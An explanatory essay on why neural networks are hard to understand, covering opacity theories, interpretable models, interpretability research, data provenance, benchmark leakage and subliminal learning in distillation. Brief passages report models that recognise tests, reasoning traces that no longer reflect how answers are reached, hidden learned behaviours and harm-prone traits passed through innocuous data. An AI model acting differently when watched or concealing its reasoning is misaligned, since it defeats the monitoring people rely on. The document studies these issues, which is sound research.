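A model that only adds up weighted inputs cannot learn to answer 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes but 0 for blue cylinders and red boxes. Let r be 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones, let b be 1 for boxes and 0 for cylinders, and suppose the model answers 1 exactly when ur + vb + c is positive. Red cylinders require u + c > 0 and blue boxes require v + c > 0, so u + v + 2c must be positive. Blue cylinders require c ≤ 0 and red boxes require u + v + c ≤ 0, so u + v + 2c must also be zero or negative, which is impossible.

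A network with two hidden units can compute |r − b|. One unit computes r − b and the other b − r, each replaces a negative result with zero, and the output adds them together. Redness now has a weight of +1 in one unit and −1 in the other. Whether red counts for or against a 1 depends on the shape, so you can't tell which from the colour weights alone.

A reader can write out the table for two inputs. The digit network has 306,936 pairs of pixels that might interact like this and about 80 million sets of three. It will not use most of them, but nobody knows in advance which ones it does use.

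In a 2016 paper, Burrell examined a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. A person might describe an 8 as two loops, or a 7 as a bar and a slanting stroke. But when Burrell displayed the weights of the network's hidden units as small pictures, they looked mostly like random noise, because nothing in training had required the network to divide the task into loops and strokes.

Her other example, a spam filter, is much simpler. It ignores word order, gives each word in an email a weight and adds up the weights, so anyone can check the sum. But people recognise junk mail by its genre, such as the phishing message or the letter from a supposed Nigerian official who needs help moving a fortune. The filter has no weight for genre, and some of the words that count towards spam are as ordinary as "our" and "visit". Someone could follow the whole calculation and still find it a strange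 reason to reject an email.

### Which properties make a network opaque?

Søgaard proposes a test for separating these possible causes, starting from two definitions. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, its inputs lead to its outputs. It is training-opaque if they can't say how its training data produced its parameters. A doctor can explain a cancer diagnosis by its input, pointing to a patch on an X-ray, or by past cases, saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

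Søgaard tests whether a property of neural networks causes opacity by adding that property alone to a model that everyone accepts as transparent, then asking whether the result is opaque. The starting models are small decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, which combine a separate probability for each feature of the input. Removing a property from a large network would be less informative, because the network could stay opaque for another reason.

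| Property | Søgaard's test case | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A decision tree with millions of nested conditions | Yes | No |
| Continuity (smoothly varying values) | Naive Bayes, which calculates with probabilities | No | No |
| Nonlinearity (effects that do not simply add up) | The rule for boxes and cylinders | No | No |
| Instrumentality (internal quantities without a fixed meaning) | A tree that uses "mass", a combination of volume and density | No | No |
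| Incrementality (learning from small batches in sequence) | The perceptron, a one-layer network whose result depends on the order of its data | No | Yes, unless every order gives the same result |

A fully open model can be hard to understand because of its size. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. If a short review has four positive words and two negative ones, "the positive words outweigh the negative ones" is a reasonable explanation of its label. If a review has thousands of each, the explanation has to mention more words than anyone can keep in mind. But the training of even a huge naive Bayes classifier is easy to explain, because each parameter is a simple count, such as how often "good" appears in positive reviews.

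How a model got its weights can't affect how hard it is to understand. A randomly initialised network could, by an extraordinary coincidence, have exactly the same weights as a trained one. The two would be equally hard to understand, even though one had never been trained.

Søgaard hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque. If this is true, replacing a network's smooth values with discrete ones or its curves with straight lines won't help much unless the network also becomes much smaller. One family of pruning methods can remove 95% of parameters with little loss of performance, but that still leaves 50,000 of every million.

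The weak point is that Søgaard alone judges whether each altered model seems transparent, without testing whether readers can follow it. Søgaard also uses "size" broadly. In reply to an imagined critic, Søgaard blames length for making a long chain of nonlinear steps hard to follow, but the difficulty is partly that each step depends on the last. And a spam filter with only twenty words would pass the test easily, but its reasons would still be as strange as those Burrell describes. The hypothesis is convincing about whether a person can trace a calculation, but that is not always enough to make sense of it.

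### Watching a network learn

Søgaard attributes training-opacity partly to missing records, since developers do not usually log the order in which a network saw its data. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that complete records would not be enough. They use "learning opacity" to mean a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and of the phenomena that result. One such phenomenon is grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to do well on new examples long after it has memorised its training examples.

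Gradient descent, the usual method of training, repeats one step many times:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ − ε × (slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ).

Here ε is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The slope for one weight depends on the current values of all the others, and changing that weight alters the slopes for the others. Stein and Raidl compare this feedback to the relation between predators and prey, where each hunt affects the population sizes, which in turn affect the success of hunts.

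In an imaginary network with only two weights, a and b, the result of training can depend on the starting weights. The network outputs a × b and is trained to output 4, with a loss of (4 − ab)² and a step size ε of 0.1. Both weights settle at 2 if they start at 1, and at −2 if they start at −1, which gives the same output. But if a starts at 1 and b at −1, the first step takes both to exactly 0. Both slopes of the loss are then zero, so the weights never change again and the output stays at 0.

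Stein and Raidl write that in real networks, the exact starting values matter less than the probability distribution from which developers draw them. They cite a 2015 experiment by Kaiming He and colleagues in which a network learned with one setting of that distribution but not with another. In a 2010 study by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, a similar change altered the error on new data by up to 12 percentage points for artificial images of shapes, but made almost no difference for handwritten digits.

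Training is also sensitive to its data. Søgaard notes that if two identical networks are trained on the same examples in different orders, different examples will influence each one.

Developers with the code, data and settings have a complete description of the process they are studying, unlike weather forecasters, who can never measure the atmosphere exactly. According to Stein and Raidl, these developers still cannot predict even roughly what a choice will do without running the training, so they often choose settings by trial and error. Stein and Raidl suggest that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because a method that was not sensitive to these choices would no longer learn in the same way. That is possible, but their own examples also provide evidence against it. Glorot, Bengio and He studied the failures, worked out better ways to choose starting weights, and made those failures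 less common, so researchers can evidently learn to control a sensitive process without being able to predict all of it.

### Using a simpler model instead

If large models are hard to read, developers could use small ones instead, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She objects to the common practice of training an opaque model and then adding a post hoc explanation. If an explanation always agreed with the model, it could replace the model. If it agrees nine times out of ten, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

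Her best-known example is a rule that a computer derived from the Broward County records. It predicts a new arrest if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The model was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could check it in court without an expert and could object, for instance, that it treats young men more harshly than young women.

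Rudin argues that a model simple enough to read need not be less accurate when the data are arranged in meaningful columns, such as age, income or blood pressure, though many engineers assume it must be. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, provides good evidence for her view. It describes an interpretable model that predicted deaths among about 14,000 pneumonia patients. The model drew one curve for each fact about the patient, added a few charts for pairs of facts, and summed the results. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the patient who died as the higher risk about 86% of the time, compared with about 85% for a random forest, which averages hundreds of decision trees and is much harder to follow.

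The readable model had also learned a dangerous pattern, that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the hospitals' records because doctors sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have sent home asthmatic patients who urgently needed treatment. Doctors could see the asthma term in the readable model and remove it, but a neural network trained on the same records would probably have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

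The case is weaker for images, sound and text, where a single pixel or letter means little. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Rudin's group built an image classifier that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures. Its accuracy came close to that of ordinary networks, but a deep network still decides which parts look alike, so the hardest step remains opaque. Nobody has built a model that writes like a large language model and that a person can follow by hand.

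Rudin also relies on the fact that very different models can fit the same data almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. He imagined choosing the best 5 of 30 variables for a prediction. Of the roughly 140,000 possible choices, several may predict nearly as well as the best one while implying that different variables matter. Rudin reasons that if so many accurate models exist, at least one is probably simple. This is reasonable but not guaranteed, and finding the simple model can take a lot of computation.

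People should also be cautious about what they learn from a simple model, because an equally accurate one may work differently. Reading a rule that uses age and prior offences shows how that rule works, but another rule of equal accuracy might use neither. The choice of model can also determine what happens to someone. Marx, Calmon and Ustun tested linear models on the COMPAS data in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020) and found that a model 1% less accurate than the best one could give more than 17% of people a different prediction. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model within that margin the developers chose. Those people could not learn from the published model that an equally defensible one would have treated them differently.

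### Looking inside the network

For large language models, the remaining option is to study the trained network itself. Mechanistic interpretability does this, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes its aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities. Researchers look for features, which are quantities inside the network that correspond to something recognisable.

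To find what a hidden unit, or neuron, responds to, a researcher runs a large amount of text through the model and collects the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. If the passages are all about Colorado, "Colorado" is a candidate description. The researcher then checks whether that description predicts the neuron's activity on new text. The most convincing check is to switch the neuron off or force it on and see whether the output changes as the description implies.

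Early researchers found many neurons that they could not interpret this way. One neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic because they appear to have several unrelated functions. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons. A sheet of paper has only two dimensions, but three arrows drawn on it can point in well-separated directions. Similarly, a layer can hold more concepts than it has neurons if few of the concepts are active at once.

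Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the patterns. If h is the list of a layer's activations, the autoencoder approximates it as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ,

where each d is a direction that may correspond to a concept and each f measures how strongly that concept is present. Training rewards a close approximation in which almost all the f's are zero. In 2024 Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models this way. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought the bridge into almost every conversation.

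Results like this encouraged large ambitions. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described something like a precise MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". He thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track.

By the end of that year there were reasons for doubt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares interpretability research to a brain-imaging study that put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for chance. The paper cites evidence that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.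 It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and measuring its uncertainty. Also in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing practical problems and measuring progress on them (Nanda, Engels et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

### The return to single neurons

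In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. He had helped to produce the original evidence for superposition and now thinks that he and his colleagues misread it. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles", and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, researchers on a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by a generous measure.

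Cammarata thinks that many of a neuron's apparently unrelated functions developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later detected "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic. The estimate of 90% is rough and comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one treats as a single thing.

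His colleagues at the company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), provided firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a model that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Automated agents then wrote short descriptions of the neurons, which a second model used to judge with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate a neuron. But the comparison was with random text, and a passage about Colorado is easier to distinguish from a random passage than from one about Utah.

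*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. It describes a neuron that is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron contributes the name "John" to both, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

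The neuron results come from reading the neurons' contributions with the J-lens, a technique that estimates which words an internal state makes more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy data can corrupt the averages the J-lens uses, and they offer a corrected version. This doesn't overturn the neuron results, but the J-lens may make some neurons look clearer or more confusing than they are.

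These findings weaken the claim that a network's internal representations are foreign to people, but they do less to address the problem of size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's removal test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear description, nobody could keep 286,000 descriptions in mind to follow how the model chose a single word. Søgaard's argument about long film reviews applies here almost unchanged.

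Partial understanding can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that a model had learned in further training. Shone and Dunlap also examined methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

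On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction like Google DeepMind's. The team's main goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that recent models' written reasoning has become a less dependable guide to how they reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. A monitor only has to detect activity that signals trouble, a far more modest goal than Amodei's scan.

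### Is reliability enough?

Some philosophers think that people can reasonably use a model without understanding it. Alex John London argues this about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium steadies moods. They rely on trials that show what a drug does. London argues that hospitals should judge diagnostic models the same way, and that insisting on an explanation could harm patients if the explainable model is less accurate.

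Juan Durán and Nico Formanek reach a similar conclusion about computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They accept that nobody can follow every step of a large simulation. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a researcher may still be justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that usually gives correct ones. They name four kinds of evidence for this:

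- technical checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match the world,
- tests of whether the results hold when the assumptions change,
- the record of past successes and failures, and
- the judgment of experts.

Søgaard adds that opacity matters only if a more transparent alternative exists, and the alternative is often a person. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses Eric, who also has them, neither he nor Mary can be sure that the eyebrows played no part, because people are poor judges of their own motives. An investigator could inspect every calculation in a network and run it on thousands of altered photographs of Eric, but could do neither with Mary. This is a fair reply to anyone who holds machines to a standard that no doctor meets, but one model may diagnose people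 in hundreds of hospitals, while Mary's bias affects only her own patients.

The pneumonia study raises a problem for the argument from reliability. A model that rated asthmatic patients as low risk correctly predicted deaths in the records, so it would have scored well on ordinary accuracy tests. London could rightly answer that the hospital should test the model for the decision it will inform, just as regulators approve a drug for a particular use. But a trial would have revealed the mistake by harming patients, whereas doctors found it in the interpretable model by reading one term.

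The comparison with drugs also has limits. Aspirin tablets are nearly identical, and the human body changes slowly. A diagnostic model may be used with a new scanner or a different population next month, and nobody can tell which changes will matter without knowing what the model's predictions depend on. Durán and Formanek's evidence is also easier to gather for simulations, since engineers can check a simulation of airflow against well-established physics. There is no comparable theory of what a model that reads X-rays or assesses borrowers should compute.

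A model's reliability also doesn't answer some people's questions. A defendant like Loomis wants to know whether his own score is right and whether its grounds are fair, and a good average record doesn't establish either.

Finally, the argument assumes that a system behaves in use as it did in testing. This assumption is safe for aspirin but less safe for recent models that can detect a test, the case that concerned Rost. More tests of the same sort would not remove the doubt, because a model that recognises one test may recognise the next. Evidence from inside the network could help, even without a complete explanation, if a monitor can detect during ordinary use that the model is working differently from how it worked in testing.

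## How do data pipelines hide where a model's behaviour comes from?

The doctors in the pneumonia study could explain why their model treated asthma as protective, because they knew how the hospitals had cared for the patients in the records. Developers of language models seldom know their data that well. The text comes from billions of documents, and most of the steps between a web page and a trained model discard part of the text's provenance, the record of where it came from and what people did to it.

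### From a web page to a model

Suppose a nurse writes on a forum that children with chickenpox should not take aspirin. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, copies the discussion. The developer's software then strips out menus, adverts and layout to leave plain text. This can also remove the nurse's name, the date, the site's terms of use and any sign of which comment answered which. Some developers keep the web address so that a reader can return to the original, but many datasets don't identify their web sources.

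Developers also buy text from publishers and may train on their customers' conversations. The contracts are usually confidential and the conversations private. An outsider may know that a newspaper has signed a deal, but not which articles the developer trained the model on or how many times.

Next, the developer filters the text. Software removes duplicates, text in unwanted languages and pages that a quality classifier scores poorly. The classifier is often a trained model too, so it reflects someone's earlier choice of good and bad pages. If the nurse's post appeared on ten sites, the developer may keep one copy and lose the other nine addresses. The finished dataset contains no trace of the rejected pages, so a researcher who finds few posts by nurses can't tell whether nurses wrote little or the filter rejected what they wrote.

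After training a model on this mass of text (pretraining), developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples (fine-tuning). People write some of these examples, or choose the better of two answers. If three workers vote two to one for the more cautious of two answers about aspirin, the dataset may record only the winning answer, leaving out the disagreement, the instructions the workers followed and whether any of them knew medicine.

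Other models write many of the remaining examples. A developer asks a strong model for thousands of questions and answers, throws out the poor ones and trains on the rest. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, measured the growth of such synthetic text in public fine-tuning datasets. In 2020 its volume was less than 0.1% of that of encyclopedia text, and by 2024 it had reached 10%. The most common source, listed for 15% of the synthetic datasets, was "ChatGPT" with no version given. ChatGPT has run on many models, so this label does not identify the one that wrote the text.

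People then merge datasets into collections, reformat them, and merge the collections again. *OpenDataArena* (2025) tried to trace how fine-tuning datasets derive from one another, and had to piece this together from papers, repositories and technical blogs, which rarely use a standard form. By this stage the nurse's warning may survive only as a sentence in a synthetic answer, in a dataset that is part of two collections.

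Developers could preserve most of this history. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes recording the source, collection method and licence of each part of the data, the filtering rules, the version used in each training run, and any exceptions that managers approved. Datasheets, which are standard documents about a dataset, include some of the same information. But training mixes the effects of all the examples in one set of weights, with no record of which examples shaped each weight.

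### Missing and mistaken licences

A dataset's licence is one of the easier parts of its history to check, because it is often a single line. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine learning researchers, used licences to measure how much information had gone missing. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the group's first audit, traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections back to their creators and compared the creators' licences with the labels on three websites where developers find data.

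| Website | No licence listed | Same category as the audit | More permissive than the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

After tracing the datasets, the auditors still found no licence for about 30%. They suspect that contributors often mistook a repository's code licence for a data licence. They also found that after several rounds of repackaging, the original sources of the text were often lost or little known. "Undisclosed web" was the second most common individual source, after Wikipedia.

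The audit found that 66% of Hugging Face's licences were in the wrong category, but in about three quarters of these cases the label was missing rather than false, because the website did not list the licence the creator had chosen. The clearest errors were 122 datasets that Hugging Face labelled as open to commercial use and the auditors classed as non-commercial or academic-only. Some of these are debatable, because the auditors counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence.

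For the 2024 follow-up, Longpre and colleagues examined 3,916 text, speech and video datasets, checking the terms of their sources as well as their licences. Only 25% of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence. But datasets with at least one source that restricted commercial use held 99.8% of the text, often because a company's model had generated some of it. Such datasets held 78% of the speech and 99% of the video. Because one restricted source is enough for a whole dataset to count, these figures do not mean that nearly all the content is itself restricted.

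*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) extends this work from datasets to models. It reports that of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, 29.6% name the model they started from and only 7.1% name any training dataset. Many of these models are probably obscure experiments, since fewer than 8% had received a single "like". Still, these missing records limit what anyone can trace. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) could follow licence labels from datasets to finished applications only for models that declare their data, so its results don't show whether the other models have better or worse records.

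### Test answers in the training data

Poor records also make it hard to tell whether a test score is valid. Information about the held-back test examples may have got into training, a problem called leakage.

Suppose a hospital builds a model to detect a disease in chest scans, and the model has not learned to detect it. Half the patients have the disease, so the model would be right about half the time on new patients. But the team split the data by scan instead of by patient, and 40 of the 100 test scans belong to patients whose other scans were in the training data. If the model recognises those patients by the shape of their ribs and repeats their earlier diagnoses, it gets all 40 right. It also gets about 30 of the other 60 right by chance, so the team reports an accuracy of about 70%.

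In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) deliberately introduced leaks into tests on 2,047 tabular datasets and measured the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Reporting whichever of several models did best on the test data raised this probability by 0.040 on average and inflated it in 92% of datasets. Mistakes such as rescaling the data before splitting it, which textbooks often warn against, changed it by no more than 0.005. Copies of test rows in the training data could have the largest effect, especially in models that easily memorise single rows, such as decision trees.

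Leakage has damaged published science. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected reviews from 17 fields in which specialists had found errors affecting 329 papers. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), put the number at 294. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, including 156 of the 171 papers examined in one review of law. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the list vastly underestimates the problem, since in many fields a systematic search finds leakage in most of the sampled studies. The total does not give an error rate for science as a whole, because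 it depends on which fields researchers have checked.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predicted civil wars. Four papers had claimed that complex models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. In another, the inputs included stand-ins for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models had no substantial advantage. So although Roth found that mistakes in preparing data have small effects on average, they can still have a large effect in a particular study. Nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers, because the errors were in the code and the handling of the data.

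Language models are especially exposed to leaked test questions, because people post the questions and answers online. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models that have only been pretrained) by giving each a few solved examples and a test question, then letting it keep writing after it answered. Another test question counted as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with the official answer, when neither was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including the misspelling "examble" in one of them. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%.

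When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. The lower score probably understates its ability, since it might have solved some of those questions anyway. The recitations show that the questions were in the training data, but not whether Baidu included them deliberately.

### Models built on other models

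A company can also begin with another company's model. If the weights are public, it can fine-tune them. If it can only buy answers, it can use distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's output. In the simplest form, the student learns to predict each word of the teacher's answers. If the developer can also see the probability p that the teacher gives to each possible next word, the student can adjust its own probabilities, q, to reduce

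Σ p log(p/q),

where the sum runs over all possible words. Suppose the teacher gives "owl" and "cat" a probability of 0.5 each, and the student gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51, and it reaches zero when the two models agree. The student can therefore learn how likely the teacher was to write "owl" from a text that contains only "cat".

Customers may be unable to find out about either kind of ancestry. On March 19, 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that the announcement presented the model as Cursor's own and named no outside base model. Users began asking what the model was built on. The next day the Chinese company Moonshot AI congratulated Cursor and confirmed that Composer 2 was built on its model Kimi K2.5,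 in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start.

Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership through another company, Fireworks AI, so this was a failure to disclose, not evidence of theft. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). That figure measures effort, not the share of Composer 2's behaviour that comes from Kimi. Cursor's later training might have removed a weakness in Kimi or left it intact. Knowing the base model at least tells a customer which earlier tests are relevant, including for the next version, Composer 2.5, which also uses Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. But it doesn't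 show what text Moonshot trained Kimi on, and nobody can determine that from the public weights.

### Learning to like wolves from numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data that has no apparent connection with the trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), as follows.

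1. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They deleted every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a student, which was a copy of the same model without the instruction about the animal, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal, using 50 different questions 100 times each.

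When the animal was a wolf, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

An imaginary model with two weights, a and b, shows how this is possible. The sum a + b determines which numbers the model writes, and a alone determines how much it favours wolves. Teacher and student both start with a = 1 and b = 1. Training the teacher to favour wolves raises its a to 2, so its sum becomes 3. The student trains only to match that sum. Both weights affect the sum equally, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount, and the student ends with a = 1.5 and b = 1.5. It now favours wolves more than before, although none of its training examples were about wolves.

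The result depends on the student's starting weights. A student that began with a = 0 and b = 4 would have to lower its sum to reach 3, and would end with a = −0.5 and a lower preference for wolves. Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical argument that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's output moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction. They also found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that shared starting weights were necessary.

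Later work shows that it is not. In the imaginary model, a student that began with a = 0 and b = 1 would also come to like wolves more, so an unrelated student may happen to move the right way. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small models called Pythia. They counted how many students favoured the chosen animal more than any comparable student trained on numbers from an unmodified teacher. When teacher and student were copies of one model, 97% did, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in different orders, 19% did, which is still far more than chance would produce, but their typical gain was less than one point. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) also describes weaker and less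 stable transfer between different model families.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with the model's default system prompt in place. When they left it out of the questions, the figure for wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. They attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights and leaving the original ones fixed. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues got transfer while training all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation, but their model was tiny by current standards.

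Someone who read all 10,000 replies would find only numbers, but part of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues kept the frequency of each number but otherwise chose the numbers at random, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% remained in OLMo, another family of models. An auditor who had numbers from the unmodified teacher might notice that some had become more common. The auditor would still have no reason to connect them with wolves without testing the teacher itself, which is possible only if someone recorded which model it was.

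Training on a model's ordinary answers can pass on more serious traits than a liking for wolves. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to risk harming people to achieve a business goal. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen trained student models from several families on only the correct answers. They then gave the students workplace decisions. IBM's Granite model avoided the harmful option 51.5% of the time after training on the more cautious version's answers, and 28.1% of the time after training on the other's.

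The two teachers would have chosen different next words at about 2% of positions in the answers, often ordinary words such as "how". Leaving those positions out of training reduced Granite's gap from 23 percentage points to under 10. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect. But Granite's students hardly differed when their teachers were made from a Mistral model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports a similar effect for values. Teachers trained on opinion questions passed their preferences to students through exam-style tasks that contained no such questions.

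A developer who checks synthetic data only for correct answers and offensive content would have approved all of these datasets. A buyer therefore also needs to know which teacher model generated the data and how that model had been trained.

### Tracing an answer back to its sources

Researchers have two main ways to connect a model's output with its training data. One is to estimate influence, which means how much the output would change if a particular example had been missing. The direct method is to remove the example, train the model again and compare, but nobody can repeat the training of a large model for each of billions of documents. The usual shortcut estimates the change from the finished model. If there were n training examples, removing one changes the loss on an answer by approximately

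(1/n) × gᵀH⁻¹e.

Here g lists how the loss on the answer changes with each weight, e lists the same for the training example, and H records how the slopes of the average loss over all n training examples change as the weights change. H has a row and a column for every weight, so even for the digit network, with 79,510 parameters, it would have about 6.3 billion entries. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) consider the method unworkable for models trained on trillions of words.

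Some approximations take less computation, but it is hard to tell how good they are. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test in which researchers fine-tune a language model on a set of abstracts and identify the facts that the model gets right only after fine-tuning. They then check whether a tracing method can pick out the abstracts that state those facts. An abstract that states a fact is a plausible source, but the model may have depended more on a different one, so success in this test is indirect evidence of what caused the model's answer.

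The other approach is to search for matching text. OLMoTrace does this for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. It finds the longest passages in an answer that also occur word for word in the training data, and keeps those with the least common combinations of words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. A sorted index lets it search 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user could open the web pages with the same wording and judge whether they were reliable.

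This establishes that the words were in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn that it does not show that the documents caused the answer or support it as evidence. If a thousand pages give the date of the Space Needle, deleting the one on the screen would probably not change the answer. The model may also have relied on pages that state the fact in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did much worse than another method on longer passages of code whose variables had been renamed, because each new name interrupts the match. Searching for matching words also would not connect a student's remark about wolves with a list of numbers.

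Tang and colleagues could attribute their student models' preferences to the numbers because they also trained comparison students on numbers from an unmodified teacher. A trace does not include this comparison. Running it is affordable for a small model and a few thousand examples, but for the pretraining of a large model it would cost as much as building the model again.

### What fully open models make possible

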